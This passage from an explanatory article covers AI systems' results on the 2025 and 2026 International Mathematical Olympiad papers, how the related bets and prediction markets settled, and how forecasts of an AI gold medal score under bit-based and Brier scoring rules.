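two points below the gold cutoff. The same adjustment would also bring Kimi K3 down to 27, although it is a harsher assumption in that case, because the AI graders gave Kimi's proof of problem 3 full marks. The price is still striking for three complete olympiad proofs, but the gold-level score is doubtful. Cline nevertheless predicted that models running on a phone would solve the 2027 problems.

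### Were the 2026 problems hard enough?

Greg Burnham had complained that the 2025 exam left a wide gap between five easy or medium problems and one "brutal" one. Chen made the same complaint in his post about the contest. He had woken at 5 a.m. to try the 2025 problem 3 and had written a full solution by 6, although he usually feels lucky to solve a problem 3 within 4.5 hours. He wanted to see how models would do on problems between the two extremes.

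The 2026 paper was a harder test for them. The median contestant scored at most one point on each of problems 2, 3 and 6, and the gold cutoff was 29, down from 35 in 2025. Problem 6 was clearly easier than the 2025 Problem 6, since four of the six US contestants solved it completely, while only six people in the whole contest had solved the 2025 problem. Problem 3 may have been nearly as hard as the 2025 Problem 6. At least seven of the 666 contestants solved it, because seven had perfect scores, but the Americans who finished 9th and 13th earned only 4 points on it.

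Some problems were also much easier for AI systems than for people. The median contestant scored 2 on problem 5, but seven of the eight models in Cline's test earned full marks. Problems 3 and 6 were hard for both, and they account for the whole 12-point gap between RedNote's system and NVIDIA's.

Perfect scores on this paper show that the best systems had no general weakness in any subject it covered. They are weaker evidence of ability on the hardest combinatorics problems, such as problem 6 from 2025, because a single paper has room for only one or two such problems. Research results are better evidence of that ability. Cline reported that, by the time of its test, models had solved many of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a large share of which are in combinatorics.

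## How the bets and markets were settled, and how the forecasts score

After the July 2025 results, the main Manifold market settled as "Yes", another closed as "No", and "Yes" on Polymarket ended up selling for a tenth of a cent. All three were based on the same scores, but their questions were worded differently. Paul Christiano had written the most detailed conditions shortly before the contest.

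### Checking the results against Christiano's conditions

In his 2025 comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano promised to concede after a "credible public announcement" that an AI built before July 15 had solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold. He counted an AI as built if the software was written, the computers physically existed, and someone had chosen the program and settings for the attempt. A company therefore couldn't claim gold by arguing that its AI would have succeeded with more chips.

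The table applies his conditions to the four companies that reported results in July. The entry for Harmonic's time comes from a trader's review in Manifold's *Will an AI get bronze or silver (but not gold)*. The trader wrote that Harmonic acknowledged going over the time limit on some problems.

| Condition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Harmonic | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes after seeing the problems | No sign of any; announced 3 days after the exam | No sign of any; announced 5 days after | No sign of any; announced 12 days after, as the IMO had asked | No sign of any; submitted proofs 2 days after |
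| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Yes | Yes | No | No, up to three days for one problem |
| Five complete solutions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, four by the deadline |
| Defensible marking | Three former medalists | IMO coordinators | Lean and a geometry program | Lean, a geometry program and the IMO |
| All conditions met? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The first two rows rely on the companies' own statements. Christiano had promised to give companies the benefit of the doubt about changes if they made their attempt within a week of the contest, and neither result could have passed without that promise.

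Christiano's conditions allow a system to write many candidate proofs as long as the system itself chose which one to submit, so the companies' undisclosed methods of selecting proofs don't by themselves violate them. The conditions also don't forbid the solved problems and general tips that Google gave its model, if Google chose them before the exam.

He did not want to "quibble" over whether a proof deserved 6 points or 7. If it was really uncertain whether a set of proofs would earn full credit on enough problems, he would settle at his own probability that they would, assuming a capable team leader argued for them before the Jury. He would lean towards pessimism about a proof too long for any contestant to write.

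If OpenAI's odd proofs had been the only ones, Christiano might have conceded only part of the bet. With a 5 percent chance of a deduction on each of five proofs, the chance of no deductions would have been about 77 percent, and he would have conceded that share. But the bet required only one AI to succeed, and the IMO had confirmed Google's 35 points.

The trader's review also led to a fifth company, Huawei. Another trader found Chinese reports that Huawei's AI had scored 34 on the 2025 paper, one point below gold. The reports quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, calling it "a remarkable result".

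### How the bet closed

The main market had stood at about 40 percent just before OpenAI's announcement, according to a commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025). It then jumped to 93 percent, which multiplied the odds by

(0.93 / 0.07) / (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 20.

DeepMind's silver-level score in 2024 had multiplied them by at most 10. Even so, the commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* who reported the 93 percent thought OpenAI's result didn't yet meet the bet's standards, though it came close to a win for Eliezer Yudkowsky.

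The market settled as "Yes" after Christiano confirmed the result, according to a later comment in the same discussion. Before the contest, Yudkowsky had written that he expected he and Christiano would work out how their debate had settled and "hopefully write that up". The comment mentions only Christiano's confirmation, which was enough under the market's rules. Traders had argued for a year over whether a system finished between July and December 2025 would count, but this didn't affect the settlement because the results came within days of the exam.

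Another Manifold page with the same title is marked "Resolved N/A" and is easy to mistake for the main market. It was a sweepstakes version, with prizes that players could redeem for cash. It was cancelled on December 9, 2024, seven months before the contest, so the cancellation had nothing to do with the results. A trader who asked on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* why it had closed was told that the criteria weren't good enough for a sweepstakes and that Manifold had converted the market "in haste".

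Yudkowsky therefore gained the agreed one bit of credibility. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the Manifold market's creator had calculated that, if each man started with 1,000 units of play money, the bet was equivalent to Christiano staking 333 units against Yudkowsky's 37.

Christiano's other forecast, a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of any contest from 2022 to 2025, did better. Under his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6, which none of the systems solved. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wrote that the bet was not "super clear cut". Christiano still lost on the terms he had set, because the one bit depended only on whether an AI won gold. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so their forecasts on it cannot be compared.

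Mowshowitz was also the agreed judge of the $500 bet between Kelvin and Michael Vassar. Kelvin won under the bet's terms, and Mowshowitz accepted both companies' scores in his post, so an appeal to him would probably have failed. It is unconfirmed whether Vassar has paid.

### The same event with other wording

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) asked whether the public could get gold-level solutions from a model available before the contest. Its creator settled it as "No" on July 29, citing MathArena's test, in which the best such model scored 13 points. A trader objected that Huang and Yang had just obtained five solutions from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro. The creator replied that Huang and Yang had given the model hints.

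That was a good reason to reject the first version of Huang and Yang's work, but the creator also thought it "extraordinarily unlikely" that a prompting strategy could bring one of these models to gold in 2025 and then, unchanged, to gold or near-gold in 2026. He said he would pay everyone who had bet on "Yes" twice their lost winnings if one did. Huang and Yang later managed without hints, and their procedure also worked very well on a new university contest. These results are not the test he specified, but they make his confidence look excessive. His "No" is still defensible, since no outside marker had confirmed the five solutions, but he could have judged much better evidence if he had waited a few months.

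The largest market by money, Polymarket's 2025 contract, ended very differently from Christiano's bet. It attracted 929 traders and about $1 million in trading, and would resolve "Yes" only if the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize declared a winner. In the last recorded trades, "Yes" cost 0.1 cents and "No" cost 99.9. One trader paid $99.90 for 100 "No" contracts, which could earn at most 10 cents. Given these prices, the contract almost certainly resolved "No", five months after two language models had reached gold level.

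Kalshi's contract depended on the people behind the same two projects and probably ended the same way. But its wording was slightly looser, because it did not require the AI to win their challenge or prize.

Polymarket's 2026 contract repeated the 2025 rule. In June 2026, shortly before the contest, small trades priced "Yes" at 82 cents. By August, Polymarket showed prices of 15 and 22 percent, even though AI systems had achieved several perfect scores. The price probably fell because the year's only contest had passed without either body recognising a winner. Only $10,014 had changed hands, so a few people could have moved the price.

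On Metaculus, both long-running questions were still open in October 2025, because neither OpenAI nor Google had released its winning model. Forecasters expected an open-source AI to reach gold by August 15, 2026, and a publicly available language model by July 7, 2026. DeepSeekMath-V2 came out in November, when the 2025 exam was still the most recent. It may satisfy the open-source question, if Metaculus treats open weights as open source and accepts DeepSeek's own report of its score. If so, the October forecast for that question was almost nine months too late, even though it was made only weeks before the model came out.

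The table lists how each question ended, or how it last stood if its settlement is unconfirmed.

| Question | What it required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's main market | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges a gold | Yes |
| Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, mathematics option | Gold before the end of 2025 | Yes |
| Manifold, 2025 paper only | Gold within the students' time limit | Conditions met; settlement unconfirmed |
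| Manifold, public AI | A model accessible before the contest | No |
| Manifold, bronze or silver | A medal-level score below gold | 75 percent after the July results; settlement unconfirmed |
| Kelvin and Vassar's $500 bet | Gold by any AI on the latest exam | Conditions met; payment unconfirmed |
| Polymarket, 2025 | The Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize shows a winner | "Yes" at 0.1 cents in the last trades |
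| Kalshi, before 2026 | Verification by the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | Unconfirmed; 30 cents in April 2025 |
| Metaculus 6728 | Gold by an open-source AI | Open in October 2025 |
| Metaculus 26754 | Gold by a publicly available language model | Open in October 2025 |
| Polymarket, 2026 | Same as in 2025 | Runs until December 31, 2026 |

The time limit made the bronze-or-silver market hard to settle. Its creator had refused to count DeepMind's 2024 score because the systems took too long. ByteDance's system also took too long to reach its silver-level score in 2025. That left Huawei's 34 points, but the traders who discussed that score did not say how long Huawei's system had run.

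### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number, so that people can compare forecasts. One rule measures surprise in bits. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the surprise is

−log₂ p.

The penalty is 1 bit for a forecast that gave the actual outcome a 50 percent chance, 2 bits for 25 percent, and one more bit for each further halving. A forecast of 100 percent has a penalty of 0, and a forecast of 0 percent has an infinite penalty.

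The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. For an event that happened, it is

(1 − p)²,

so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

Both rules reward honesty. If the real chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is

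q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can change only the first part, which is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating in either direction therefore makes the expected score worse.

The next table scores the main forecasts, assuming the July 2025 results count as gold. The XPT is the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Forecast | Date | Probability | Surprise in bits | Brier score |
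|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | November 2021 | 8% | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16% | At most 2.6 | At most 0.71 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 0.95 |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Manifold's main market | July 25, 2024 | 69% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Manifold's main market | February 2025 | 91% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
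| Manifold's main market | July 12, 2025 | 45% | 1.2 | 0.30 |

The two rules treat very low probabilities differently. The superforecasters' Brier score is only about 14 percent worse than the experts', because both are close to the maximum of 1. The two groups' scores differ by 1.9 bits, because the experts gave gold almost four times the probability. Bits are more useful here, since the main disagreement before 2024 was about how unlikely gold was. Bits also match the terms of the bet, since Yudkowsky's lead over Christiano is exactly one bit.

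### What the scores can't compare

The forecasters in the table didn't have the same information. Those who forecast in 2021 were looking four years ahead, with almost no results to extrapolate from. By July 2025, traders had seen a silver-level score and rapid progress by reasoning models. The market's 1.2 bits therefore do not mean that its traders were better forecasters than Yudkowsky was in 2021.

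Comparisons between people who forecast at the same time, such as Yudkowsky and Christiano or the experts and the superforecasters, are fairer, but they still concern only one event. An event with an 8 percent chance happens about once in 12 tries, so a single gold can't show that 8 percent was a mistake. The experts did better than the superforecasters on this question but had little lead across the tournament as a whole.

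The main market's forecast was much closer to the truth in February 2025 than three days before the contest, even though traders had five more months of evidence by then. Doubts about how the market would be settled seem to explain only part of the fall in its probability.

A question's wording can turn a poor score into a good one. Kalshi's price of 30 cents gives 1.7 bits of surprise if it is read as a forecast of gold. But if the contract ended as "No", its traders had given the right outcome 70 percent, and the surprise is only 0.5 bits. The Metaculus crowd gave 8 percent on a question that required an open-source system. If DeepSeekMath-V2 doesn't count, no such system reached gold by the end of 2025, and the surprise drops from 3.6 bits to 0.1.

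Forecasts of a date need a different comparison. Mowshowitz quoted a list of Metaculus median dates for an AI gold, which also fills in some of the missing history of question 6728.

| Forecast made in July | Median year | Predicted wait | Actual wait until July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2043 | 22 years | 4 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 7 years | 3 years |
| 2023 | 2028 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 2024 | 2026 | 2 years | 1 year |

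The forecasts went from being 18 years too late to 1 year too late, but the predicted wait was always at least twice the actual one. The open-source rule accounts for only a small part of this, since counting to DeepSeekMath-V2's release instead would add only about four months to each actual wait.

### Did anyone foresee a language model winning?

Many forecasts did not say what kind of AI would reach gold. In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Cole Wyeth wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to happen". Garrett Baker objected that the date and the company were still news, and pointed to the market price of about 40 percent. Wyeth, who had bought "Yes" at around 20 percent, accepted that many people hadn't expected gold so soon.

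Another participant, cdt, thought people were confusing two forecasts. Cdt argued that it had been reasonable to expect gold from Google DeepMind with something like AlphaProof, but that a general language model was "something else". After Google announced that it had also used a language model, someone told cdt that this forecast had been wrong. Cdt answered that nobody had been forecasting such a result, then clarified that many forecasts did not distinguish between the two kinds of system.

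Greg Burnham had made the distinction before the contest, writing for Epoch AI. He gave AlphaProof a 70 percent chance of gold, and a language model a 5 percent chance of solving problem 3 or 6 or finding a creative solution to any problem. Both companies' models solved problem 3, so the 5 percent forecast has a surprise of 4.3 bits and a Brier score of 0.90.

The 70 percent can't be scored in the same way, because Google reported no AlphaProof result for 2025. Giving Burnham half a bit for "gold" would credit him for a route that nobody saw succeed. But his reasoning about that route held up fairly well. He expected formal systems to solve five problems if the exam had at most one hard combinatorics problem. It had exactly one, and the formal systems from Harmonic and ByteDance each proved the other five, though not within the students' time limit.

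He wrote afterwards, in a post that Mowshowitz quoted, that he was "pretty happy" with his predictions, though he admitted that he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon. He added that more than 15 percent of contestants had solved problem 3, the highest share for a problem 3 in ten years. A LessWrong commenter estimated the chance of such an easy problem 3 at 8 percent.

Bits make it possible to separate luck with the exam from surprise about AI. Suppose Burnham had used the commenter's 8 percent and thought that a language model would solve a problem 3 that easy 60 percent of the time. This route alone has a probability of

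0.08 × 0.60 = 4.8 percent,

which is nearly all of his 5 percent. Its surprise is 4.4 bits, of which 3.6 come from the easy problem and 0.7 from the model's success, with a small difference due to rounding. On these assumptions, Burnham was mostly wrong about the exam rather than about AI. That is too generous as a verdict on gold, though, because the models also had to solve the other four problems in the same exam, and he had thought that even four solutions in total would require favorable problems.

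Cdt's claim that nobody had forecast gold from a language model was too strong. In March 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50 percent chance that a *publicly available* language model would reach gold by December 1, and any language model had to be at least as likely. They had put a quarter of their probability before June 27, and that date passed without a gold. Removing it leaves

(0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 33 percent,

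or a surprise of at most 1.6 bits. This small group did far better than Burnham on this point.

Separate scores make sense for people who gave separate probabilities, but they are risky for anyone else because a critic has to invent the missing numbers. Christiano, for example, had worried mainly about a traditional theorem prover reaching gold in a year with a cutoff of 28 or less. Instead, a language model reached gold in a year with a cutoff of 35. If he had thought that a quarter of possible golds would come from language models, his probability for that route would have been 2 percent, and his surprise 5.6 bits instead of 3.6. But he never gave such a figure, so the fair score is the one for the forecast he made.

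### Christiano's explanation of his error

Christiano explained his forecast before he knew the results, in the same comment that set out his conditions. He cited the tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and also a selection effect. Yudkowsky had chosen the olympiad from the many subjects they discussed because he disagreed most about it, and an opponent who looks for weak forecasts will tend to find them.

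A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose one in ten of a person's forecasts is badly wrong. A forecast chosen at random then has a 10 percent chance of being a bad one. An opponent who can look through ten forecasts and always recognise a bad one will find at least one with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

Yudkowsky couldn't recognise errors that reliably, but the forecast Christiano lost on was still probably worse than his typical one. That is a reason not to judge all his views on AI by it.

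Christiano thought that the original bias and a wish to be consistent had kept even his final estimate of 8 percent too low. But he did not consider this the main cause of his error, because public progress had also been much faster than he expected. The scores are consistent with that explanation, since even if the bias had halved his estimate, correcting it would have raised him only to Yudkowsky's 16 percent and reduced his surprise from 3.6 bits to 2.6.
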